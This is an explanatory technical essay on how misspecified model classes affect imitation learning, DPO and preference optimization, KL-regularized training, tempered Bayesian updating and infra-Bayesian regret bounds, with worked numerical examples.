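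The length does matter if the true distribution is missing. The following example simplifies a construction by Rohatgi and colleagues. Every request has one right answer, H tokens long, and training can choose between two models:

- Model X is perfect except on one request in a thousand. On those, it gives each correct token a probability of only 50%.
- Model Y is perfect on the rare requests. On a larger share of the others, it gives the correct first token a probability of 80% and then makes no further mistakes.

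| Answer length H | Requests on which Y is unreliable | Log loss of X | Log loss of Y | Wrong answers from X | Wrong answers from Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 0.0069 | 0.0067 | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 30% | 0.069 | 0.067 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 300 | 90% | 0.208 | 0.201 | 0.1% | 18% |

Y has the lower log loss in every row, although X is wrong far less often. A wrong answer counts as one error, but log loss adds a penalty for each of its tokens. As answers get longer, X's rare failures therefore add more to its loss, and Y can be wrong more often and still have the lower loss. The ratio of Y's wrong answers to X's is 0.6 × H, so C grows in proportion to length. Even with unlimited data, log loss would still select Y.

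The ratio can also be infinite. If X gave a single correct token a probability of zero, its log loss would be infinite, and training would choose Y even if Y were nearly always wrong. To rule this out, Rohatgi and colleagues assume that the expert never gives a token more than W times the probability that any candidate gives it. They prove that the approximation factor for log loss is then at most about H × log(W) / δ, where δ is again the chance that the guarantee fails.

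Two changes make next-token prediction more robust. A developer can split the data, train a separate model on each of several parts, and use the rest to choose among the models by comparing them in pairs. This removes the division by δ and leaves a factor of about H × log(W). About five models are enough for a 1% chance of failure, so this adds little computation.

The other change removes W, but it requires access to the expert's probabilities, which is realistic when a small model learns from a larger one. The developer mixes a tiny share of the expert's probability into the candidate's before taking the logarithm, so no single token can contribute an enormous loss. The factor is still about H, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on δ.

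No objective that adds up separate losses for each token can do fundamentally better. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every such method has a factor of at least order H on some problem, even if it knows the expert's probabilities exactly. But the misfit in their construction is only 2^−H, or about one in a million at H = 20, so the error is tiny even after multiplying by 20. The proof also uses models with separate parameters for each position, whereas real language models share parameters across positions. The result therefore shows that the factor can't be a constant in general, but not that errors are large in practice.

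A method can achieve a constant factor if it scores whole texts instead of tokens. The ρ-estimator, a technique from statistics, compares every candidate with every rival using a score that stays between −1 and 1 for each text, regardless of length. In the 100-token example, X's failures on rare requests count against it by about 0.001 on average and Y's failures by about 0.017, so the ρ-estimator picks X. The ρ-estimator is hard to compute because it has to find, for each candidate, the rival that makes that candidate look worst.

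Rohatgi and colleagues give evidence that this difficulty is fundamental. They study a simplified language model that computes each token's probability from fixed features and learns only their weights. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can reduce the factor to a constant, or to anything that grows much more slowly than every power of H. When the vocabulary has only two tokens, an algorithm that handles the text in blocks of K tokens improves the factor to about H/K. It runs in polynomial time for any fixed K, but its running time grows very quickly with K.

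These are worst cases, and Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025) point out in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* that they seem at odds with practice. Human writing probably doesn't belong to any reasonable model class, but language models trained on it work well. Moulin et al. propose making assumptions about the environment instead of the expert, namely that a known class of functions can represent the long-run value of every action under every policy. Their algorithm repeatedly searches for the value function under which the expert's choices most outperform the learner's, then shifts the learner toward actions with high value.

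With enough data, this method matches the performance of any expert, however irregular. If values are linear in known features, the number of samples needed for an error of ε grows as 1/ε². In the general case, the bound on that number grows as 1/ε⁴. The value class now has to contain the true value function, so the risk of misspecification moves from the policy class to the value class. The method also assumes that the expert and learner have the same states and actions, so it is better suited to cases where the expert is inconsistent than to cases where the learner has worse sensors or a different body.

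### Stopping when the recordings run out

So far the learner has always had to act. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) let it stop partway through a task. Their learner has recordings of an expert's states and actions in a training environment. For a new environment it has only the states, like dashcam footage that shows the road but not the driver's steering. The new environment can differ in any way, so the training recordings may give no information about how to act there. For example, a car trained only on dry roads should pull over in a blizzard.

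They ask for two guarantees. Completeness means the learner rarely stops in the training environment. Soundness means that in the new environment, the learner's costs before it stops are not much higher than the expert's. Either is trivial to meet alone, since a learner that always stops is sound and one that never stops is complete.

For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, the method works like this:

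1. Collect the candidate policies that match every recorded action, and pick one to follow.
2. Use the recordings from the new environment to choose a small set of other matching candidates, called validators.
3. Act for as long as all validators agree with the chosen policy, and stop at the first disagreement.

If the expert is among the candidates, the risk is that the learner departs from the expert before any validator disagrees with it. A few validators are enough to limit this risk, by a symmetry argument. If 20 candidates are drawn at random from the same pool, and one is labeled the expert and the other 19 validators, the chance that the expert alone is the first to disagree with the chosen policy is at most one in 20. Goel and colleagues use game theory to extend this from a random expert to any expert in the pool. The number of validators needed depends only on the tolerated failure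 rate, not on the horizon or the size of the policy class.

With about n recordings from each environment, the stopping rate and the excess cost shrink as 1/√n. A simpler method that checks each step separately would need about H² times as many recordings. Experts who act partly at random are harder to copy, because two policies can differ slightly at every step without any clear disagreement. For these experts, the method adds up the small differences and stops when the total is too large. Goel and colleagues prove that, in this setting, the number of recordings with actions must grow at least as fast as 1/ε³ for a target error of ε, so halving the error takes at least eight times as many.

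Under misspecification, there may be no candidate that matches all the recordings. Goel and colleagues therefore penalize disagreement with the recordings instead of forbidding it, and show that the guarantees worsen gradually as the misfit grows.

One drawback is that the learner completes fewer tasks. Suppose the chosen policy and 19 validators each depart from the expert in 2% of runs on familiar tasks. If no two depart in the same run, a learner that stops at every disagreement abandons 40% of those runs. Using fewer validators would reduce these needless stops, but the learner would miss more of its own errors in the new environment. A penalty can soften this trade-off, but it can't add the missing correct policy to the class.

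Soundness also covers only what happens before the learner stops. Pulling over is usually safe for a car, but a robot that stops while carrying something heavy, or an agent that stops halfway through migrating a database, may cause harm that the guarantee does not cover.

### How a limited network distorts DPO

Training on preferences has a similar problem even when the preferences themselves are perfect. DPO fits the human comparisons with the reward that the policy implies:

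implied reward = λ × log(policy's probability / reference probability),

up to a constant for each prompt.

The derivation of this formula assumes that the policy can assign any probability to any response. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) examines what happens when it can't. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so raising the probability of one response also changes others. Most reward functions are therefore not the implied reward of any policy the network can represent, and the equivalence between DPO and RLHF, including their equal distortion, no longer holds.

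Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, DPO picks the implied reward that minimizes

sum over pairs of (number of comparisons) × (KL divergence from true to implied choice probabilities).

If some implied reward matches the true one, every term can be zero, and how often annotators compared each pair doesn't matter. Otherwise, the model can't fit every pair exactly, and it fits the pairs they saw least often less accurately.

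Their main example has three responses. Call them A, B and C, with true rewards of 3, 2 and 1. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The network has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, so it can raise A only by lowering B. The implied rewards are λθ, −λθ and 0. With λ = 1, the results depend on the data as follows:

| Training | θ | Probability of A | Average true reward |
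|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons between B and C | −1.00 | 9% | 1.85 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 0.43 | 48% | 2.17 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons between A and C | 2.00 | 87% | 2.75 |
| RLHF with the correct reward | 1.00 | 66% | 2.42 |

When most comparisons are between B and C, the fit correctly estimates that B is better than C by 1. The network can represent this only with θ = −1, which also makes A look worse than C. A, the best response, becomes the least likely, and the average reward falls below that of the untrained policy. This happens even though the annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and there is enough data. When most comparisons are between A and C instead, the average reward is higher than under RLHF, but only because the policy moves further from the reference than the penalty was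 meant to allow.

RLHF avoids the reversal because its reward model can give each response its own score. The policy is just as limited, but training it on the correct reward can't reduce the average reward, since it can always stay at θ = 0. This advantage disappears if the reward model is wrong for any of the reasons in the earlier sections.

A developer who uses DPO can't avoid the problem by collecting more comparisons in the same proportions. Changing the proportions might help, but the right proportions depend on the true reward, which the comparisons were supposed to reveal.

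### Adding freedom to the implied reward

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds extra variables to the reward during fitting. If these variables could take any value, they could fit all the comparisons by themselves, and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore restricts them to changes in reward that wouldn't affect the result of RLHF, at least while the policy stays close to the reference.

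In the three-response example, θ moves the weights of A and B in opposite directions and leaves C's weight alone, so only the difference between A's reward and B's affects θ near the reference policy. The extra variables can therefore raise or lower C's reward freely, or shift A's and B's rewards by the same amount. The fit can now match all three pairs at once, because the policy accounts for the difference of 1 between A and B and the extra variables account for C. This gives λθ = 0.5 whichever pairs are most common, so the reversal disappears.

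AuxDPO only approximates the RLHF solution. With λ = 1, it produces θ = 0.5 and an average reward of 2.20, while RLHF produces θ = 1.00 and an average reward of 2.42. The two agree when λ is large, because the policy then stays near the reference. On real language models, Gopalan and colleagues report that AuxDPO consistently matched held-out human preferences better than DPO. AuxDPO still relies on the Bradley-Terry formula to connect rewards to choices.

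### Learning without an assumed link

The link function turns a difference in reward into a probability of choice. In the Bradley-Terry model it has a fixed S-shape, which people's choices may not follow. Suppose the chance of choosing the better response starts at 50% and rises by 16.7 percentage points for each unit of difference, up to a difference of 3. A difference of 1 then gives 67%, and a difference of 2.9 gives 98%. The Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1 converts these percentages to differences of 0.69 and 4.08, so the larger appears to be 5.9 times the smaller instead of 2.9 times. If the two differences belong to different prompts, the trained policy will change its behavior too much on the prompt with the larger difference, relative to the other.

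*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) drops the assumed link. It requires only that a larger difference in reward never makes the better response less likely to win, and that the same link applies to every pair. The developer sets a limit on how far the policy may move from the reference, and the target is the policy with the highest average reward within that limit.

The approach uses the same implied reward as DPO. With a KL limit, the target policy's implied reward equals the true reward, apart from a scale factor and a per-prompt constant. The constant cancels when we subtract one response's implied reward from another's, and the unknown link function can absorb the scale. So if the network can represent the target policy, the probability of each choice depends only on one number per pair of responses, which Kallus calls the index.

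The simplest of his three methods works as follows:

1. For a candidate policy, compute the index of every pair in the data.
2. Find the increasing curve from index to choice probability that makes the observed choices most likely.
3. Repeat this for other candidates, and keep the policy whose best curve fits the choices best.
4. Rescale the result so that it uses exactly the permitted distance from the reference.

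Kallus proves that the learned policy converges to the target as data accumulate, under conditions that include sufficiently varied comparisons. Two responses to a prompt are not enough, because a flexible curve could fit any difference between them. With three, the difference between the first and the third must equal the sum of the other two differences, which restricts the possible curves. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, though he does give rates for his other two methods. He tested the approach on synthetic data and on a Qwen3 language model as a proof of concept.

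All of this assumes that the network can represent the target policy, but in the three-response example it cannot. When nearly all comparisons are between B and C, the fit depends mostly on B's 73% win rate against C. An increasing curve can match that rate if θ is negative, because B then has the higher index, but if θ is positive, C has the higher index and the curve can give B a win rate of at most 50%. The method therefore picks a negative θ and, like DPO, moves probability from the best response to the second best.

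## Safeguards that do not depend on knowing what is missing

Most of the repairs described so far address a known gap, such as an unlisted feature or an unrecorded purpose. Developers who don't know what their model class leaves out can still limit the damage. They can keep the trained policy close to one they already trust, make the learner more cautious in drawing conclusions, or have it plan for the worst case among many possibilities.

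### How far a wrong reward can move a policy

Recall that training with a KL penalty multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/λ) and then divides by the total. Suppose the learned reward is within ε of the true reward for every response. The trained policy then differs from the one that the true reward would have produced as follows:

1. For each response, exp(reward/λ) is off by a factor of at most exp(ε/λ), in either direction.
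2. The total is a weighted average of these terms, so it is off by at most the same factor.
3. Each probability is the first quantity divided by the second, so it is off by a factor of at most exp(2ε/λ).

With ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.5 at λ = 0.5 and about 55 at λ = 0.05.

The loss is smaller than you would expect from these factors. If we score a policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty, then by Hoeffding's lemma the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most ε²/(2λ). The bound is 0.01 at λ = 0.5 and 0.1 at λ = 0.05. Halving the misfit ε cuts it to a quarter.

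*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* proves a bound of the same shape for a learner that must learn the reward by trying responses. In each round, the learner fits a reward to the scores it has seen, adds a bonus for responses it knows little about, and updates its policy. Over T rounds, misfit adds a term of order T × ε²/λ to the bound on total loss. If each round is an episode of H steps, the term becomes H³ × T × ε²/λ. With ε = 0.01, λ = 0.1 and constants ignored, the term is 0.001 per round for single steps, 1 per episode of ten steps and 1,000 per episode of 100 steps. An episode of 100 steps can't earn more than 100, so the bound gives no useful limit at that length, although the real loss may be much smaller.

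The learner also needs ε as an input, because the bonus has to cover the misfit. Developers who don't know ε can run the method with several guesses and add a procedure to choose among them.

All these bounds compare the trained policy with the best policy under the penalty, which may be far from the intended one. If the reference policy never gives the intended response, the trained policy can have zero loss by this measure and never give it either. Staying close to the reference can also do harm, as when RLHF's distortion grew exponentially under a KL limit.

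### Why a good average fit is not enough

The derivation requires the reward to be nearly right for every response, but developers can usually measure only its average error. Suppose all responses are equally good, and a reward model scores them correctly except for one in 10,000, which it overrates by 1. Its root-mean-square error is 0.01, and a test on 1,000 sampled responses would miss the error 90% of the time. Training raises the probability of the overrated response from 0.01% to 0.07% at λ = 0.5, 69% at λ = 0.1 and nearly 100% at λ = 0.05.

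In general, a response with a small reference probability p comes to dominate once its reward exceeds the others' by about λ × log(1/p). At λ = 0.1, this threshold is 0.9 for a response that occurs once in 10,000 times and 1.4 for one that occurs once in a million. The second response is a hundred times rarer, but the error in its reward only has to be about 1.5 times as large for it to dominate. The penalty therefore limits the effect of errors that become rare quickly enough as they grow, but if errors are heavy-tailed, some are always large enough to make up for their rarity.

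*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* describes how training amplifies such errors. It splits the reward into true quality q and a spurious part s, so that the reward is αq + (1 − α)s. Training then multiplies the probability of each quality level by

exp(αq/λ) × average of exp((1 − α)s/λ) among responses of that quality.

The second factor averages an exponential, so a few responses with a high s can dominate it. Suppose α = 0.6, λ = 0.05, and 1% of the responses at some quality level have s = 1 while the rest have s = 0. The second factor is then 31, which favors that level as much as an extra 0.29 of real quality would.

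The paper's worked example, which it calls "two-point", actually has three outputs:

| Output | Reference probability | True acceptability | Spurious score | Reward (α = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Under the reference policy, reward and acceptability have a correlation of 0.88, so the reward looks reliable. But the worst output has the highest reward. The paper gives the acceptability before training (0.743) and its limit as λ goes to zero (0.4). The values in between are more encouraging:

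| Penalty strength λ | Probability of C | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.824 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.857 |
| 0.02 | 10% | 0.850 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.555 |

Training on the flawed reward helps over a wide range of λ and does worse than no training only when λ is below about 0.008. The paper recommends a larger λ as a precaution, which seems right, but too large a λ gives up most of the benefit. The best value depends on how large and how rare the errors are, which developers don't know if they don't know what is missing.

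The paper recommends, where possible, leaving the model unchanged, sampling several responses at deployment and using a separate scorer to choose among them. Developers can then replace a faulty scorer without retraining the model. Until then, the faulty scorer still picks C whenever C is among the samples, which happens 28% of the time with 16 samples.

### Certainty about a wrong hypothesis

A KL penalty limits what a policy does with a wrong reward. Another safeguard is to limit how sure the learner becomes. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis, multiplies it by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, and rescales the results to sum to one. This works well if one of the hypotheses is true.

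Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 70% of the time or 30% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 70% by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3. After 55 heads and 45 tails, the odds are (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1, so the learner is almost certain of something false. It would pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar on heads, losing ten cents on average. A fair coin gives one side a lead of at least ten in 37% of runs of 100 flips. With more flips, the learner may become just as certain of the other hypothesis.

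A Bayesian learner has some protection even when none of its hypotheses is true. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out that its total log loss never exceeds that of any hypothesis by more than the log of one over that hypothesis's prior probability. For the coin, this limit is 0.69 over any number of flips, so the learner predicts almost as well as the better of its two hypotheses. But its beliefs may oscillate forever, its stated probabilities may not match actual frequencies, and its estimates of averages, causes and hidden variables, such as a person's goals, may be badly wrong.

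More data can even make matters worse. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, fitted a regression model that assumed the same amount of noise everywhere to data that were noisier in some places than in others. As the sample grew, the learner put its probability on more and more complex models. Their remedy, known as tempered updating, weakens the evidence with an exponent:

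new probability ∝ prior probability × (probability of the data)^rate.

A rate of 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and a rate of 0 leaves the prior unchanged. For the coin, a rate of 0.1 reduces the odds from 4,800 to 1 to 2.3 to 1. The update has the same formula as a policy trained with a KL penalty. The prior takes the place of the reference policy, the log-probability of the data takes the place of the reward, and λ is one over the rate.

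Unlike λ, the learning rate can be set from the data. Grünwald and van Ommen's method for doing this, SafeBayes, tends to give a low rate when the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate, and they found the results on their data encouraging.

Doubting a class that is in fact right slows learning. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, an ordinary Bayesian learner needs about 15 flips on average to become 99% sure, while one with a fixed rate of 0.1 needs about 138. A fixed low rate also only delays false certainty. After 10,000 flips of a fair coin, a lead of 100 for heads or tails is ordinary, and at a rate of 0.1 it again produces odds of 4,800 to 1. Even a well-chosen rate can't add a fair coin to the class. Tempering can help a learner settle on the best available hypothesis, which lowers the approximation factor but doesn't reduce the misfit. A robot that defers to people after failing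 a misfit test is even more cautious, because it stops acting on its estimate.

### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Both safeguards still use complete hypotheses, which predict everything the learner might observe. Demski and Garrabrant explain why an agent can't expect any of these to be true. The agent is part of the world, so a full model of the world would have to contain a full model of the agent, and that can't fit inside the agent. An agent that knew a prediction of its next action could also do the opposite, which creates a paradox. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Vanessa Kosoy gives these problems as a motive for infra-Bayesianism, a framework Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel.

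An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The set has to be convex, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member. If there are only two outcomes, the set is an interval. Suppose the hypothesis is that a delivery will be late with a probability between 0.3 and 0.45. The agent doesn't treat some values in this interval as likelier than others. It values each option at the lowest average payoff that any member of the set allows:

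- A ticket that pays 1 if the delivery is late is worth 0.3.
- A ticket that pays 1 if it is on time is worth 0.55.
- Both tickets together are worth 1, because one of them always pays.

The agent chooses a guaranteed 0.6 over the on-time ticket. A Bayesian who considered every value in the interval equally likely would value the ticket at 0.625 and choose it. The agent's rule favors options with a limited downside, as does scoring responses by a low quantile.

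Using sets of distributions also allows a hypothesis to describe only part of the world. Kosoy's example is a sequence of bits in which every second bit is zero. The hypothesis contains every distribution with that property, regardless of what it implies about the other bits. Those bits may follow a pattern too complex for any computer, so the hypothesis can be true even if nothing in the class describes the world completely. The agent has a prior over many such sets and learns which ones hold.

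A Bayesian can't leave the other bits open in this way, because averaging over the set produces a single distribution that assigns probabilities to all of them. This doesn't always cause problems. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a critical post, reports a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about Solomonoff induction, an idealized Bayesian method that considers every computable pattern. If every second bit is always the same, the method learns this regardless of the other bits. When the post appeared, it was an open question whether the method also learns the pattern when those bits are the same only most of the time.

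### Learning without reversing a plan

Choosing by the worst case makes it harder to learn from observations. Suppose a third of the balls in an urn are red, and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent wins 1. Otherwise the agent bets on red or black and wins 1 if the bet is correct.

Planning ahead, the agent prefers to bet on black because black and yellow balls together certainly make up two thirds of the urn, while red and yellow might make up only one third. If the agent then learns that the ball is not yellow and updates every distribution in its set by Bayes' rule, black might have a probability of zero, while red has at least one third. The agent therefore switches to red, abandoning a plan it had good reason to make.

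Infra-Bayesianism avoids this by attaching to each distribution a constant for the value of what might have happened but didn't. If black balls make up a share b of the urn, the constant is 2/3 − b, the share of yellow balls. Betting on black is worth b + (2/3 − b), which is 2/3 for every b. Betting on red is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − b), which could be as low as 1/3, so the agent still prefers black.

### What infra-Bayesian learners can guarantee

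Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved upper and lower bounds for a repeated game with hypotheses of this kind. It works as follows:

1. An adversary secretly chooses the true hypothesis from the class.
2. In each round, the learner picks an option.
3. The adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that option.
4. The learner sees an outcome from that distribution and receives a reward.

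The true hypothesis guarantees some average reward for each option. Let V be the highest of these guaranteed averages. Regret is T × V minus the learner's expected total reward over T rounds. For a broad class of linear problems, the best achievable regret is of order √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero as T grows. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended such bounds to tasks with several states.

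This amounts to a kind of graceful degradation. If the best option really yields B per round, the learner's average loss compared with it is at most

(B − V) + regret/T.

The gap B − V is how much better the world is than the true hypothesis guarantees. It measures misfit here, with an approximation factor of 1. A class can always include a true hypothesis, because "anything can happen" is one, but if that is the only true hypothesis, V is the worst possible reward and the bound is useless. The guarantee is stronger when the class includes a true hypothesis that, though incomplete, ensures a higher reward.

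Neither paper showed that a learner could achieve this in a reasonable computing time. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a special case where one can. The options and outcomes each fill a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the chosen option to the average outcome. The learner picks the option that looks best in the worst case and keeps it as long as the average outcome roughly matches what it considers possible. When the outcome doesn't match, the learner widens its set of possible outcomes. The number of these revisions grows only with the logarithm of T. Kosoy and Pathak first proved a regret of order T^(2/3), and the AI model GPT-6 Astra then improved this to √T, apart from logarithmic factors. For 10,000 rounds, that is 100 instead of 464, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

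The special case is narrow. If the outcomes fill a simplex (the shape formed by all lists of probabilities that sum to one) instead of a ball, the problem is NP-hard, so it probably has no efficient algorithm. It is also NP-hard if the options fill a general polytope. In another of the paper's examples, finding the best option for a known hypothesis is easy, but learning is still hard.

### The cost of planning for the worst

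Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a first proof-of-concept agent. In their main learning test, one option paid 1 with a probability of 0.7 and the other with a probability of 0.3. In risky worlds, the better-paying option also had a small chance of costing 1,000. The Bayesian agents had a prior probability for risky worlds, while the infra-Bayesian agent treated safe and risky worlds as a set and planned for the worse. The results for agents that always took the option they valued most were as follows:

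| Worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

In dangerous worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior, without needing that prior. In safe worlds, its regret was about equal to the loss from choosing the worse option 99 times. Every agent's model class included both kinds of world, so the test shows robustness to a bad prior but not what happens when the true world is missing. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to time, much faster than the √T growth in the theory.

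### Low regret and the hot stove

The critical post calls the general guarantees "pretty weak" because a policy with low regret can still behave foolishly. In one of its examples, an agent knows that a hot stove burns but may touch it anyway after unexpected good luck. Suppose a burn counts as a loss of 1 and a day of bad weather as a loss of 3. Each hypothesis in the class gives only a range for the daily chance of bad weather. The agent avoids the stove unless the weather has alternated perfectly between good and bad since the beginning, in which case it touches the stove every day.

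This policy has low regret under every hypothesis. If bad weather is never certain, the weather will almost surely stop alternating perfectly before long. If bad weather can be certain, the worst case is bad weather every day, with a loss of 3 a day, while alternating weather and a daily burn together give a loss of only 2.5 a day. Yet if the weather does alternate, the agent burns itself every day.

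A partial hypothesis can rule this out. Suppose the class also includes the hypothesis that every second day is good. Under that hypothesis, an agent that avoids the stove loses at most 1.5 a day, while the foolish policy can lose 2.5, so the foolish policy no longer has low regret. The hypothesis doesn't have to match the pattern exactly. Suppose the foolish policy waits for a different pattern, with bad weather on every day whose number is not divisible by a square above 1, which is 61% of days. The hypothesis that every fourth day and every ninth day is good allows bad weather on 67% of days, for a loss of 2.0. The pattern with burns gives a loss of 2.8, so even this rough hypothesis excludes the policy. Ordinary learners that consider only complete finite-state models don't get this protection, because none of those models produces the pattern. But according to the post, it is doubtful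 that anyone can say how many partial hypotheses an agent would need in the real world.

Kosoy replied that an agent has to explore, which may mean touching the stove in case doing so sometimes helps. The critic answered that this agent had already learned that the stove burns, so good weather shouldn't affect its behavior. Kosoy agreed that low regret doesn't rule out touching the stove, but argued that natural learning algorithms wouldn't do so unless a plausible hypothesis favored it. Kosoy also proposed a stricter requirement than low regret, but found that it couldn't work as stated, because two hypotheses can both be true and call for different policies. The critic seems right that the theorems allow the agent to touch the stove, though Kosoy may well be right that natural algorithms wouldn't do it. Later results have made the bounds more precise and, in one case, efficient to achieve,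 but they still measure regret against V, so they don't answer the objection.

The post also notes that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of irreversible mistakes, since a learner that has to try things can't be guaranteed low regret if one attempt may be fatal. In Kosoy and Pathak's game, the learner knows its reward function from the start, and its worst-case planning covers only what the world might do. This can protect it from a wrong model of its surroundings, including the people in them. But if the reward omits something people care about, the learner's worst case won't account for it either.
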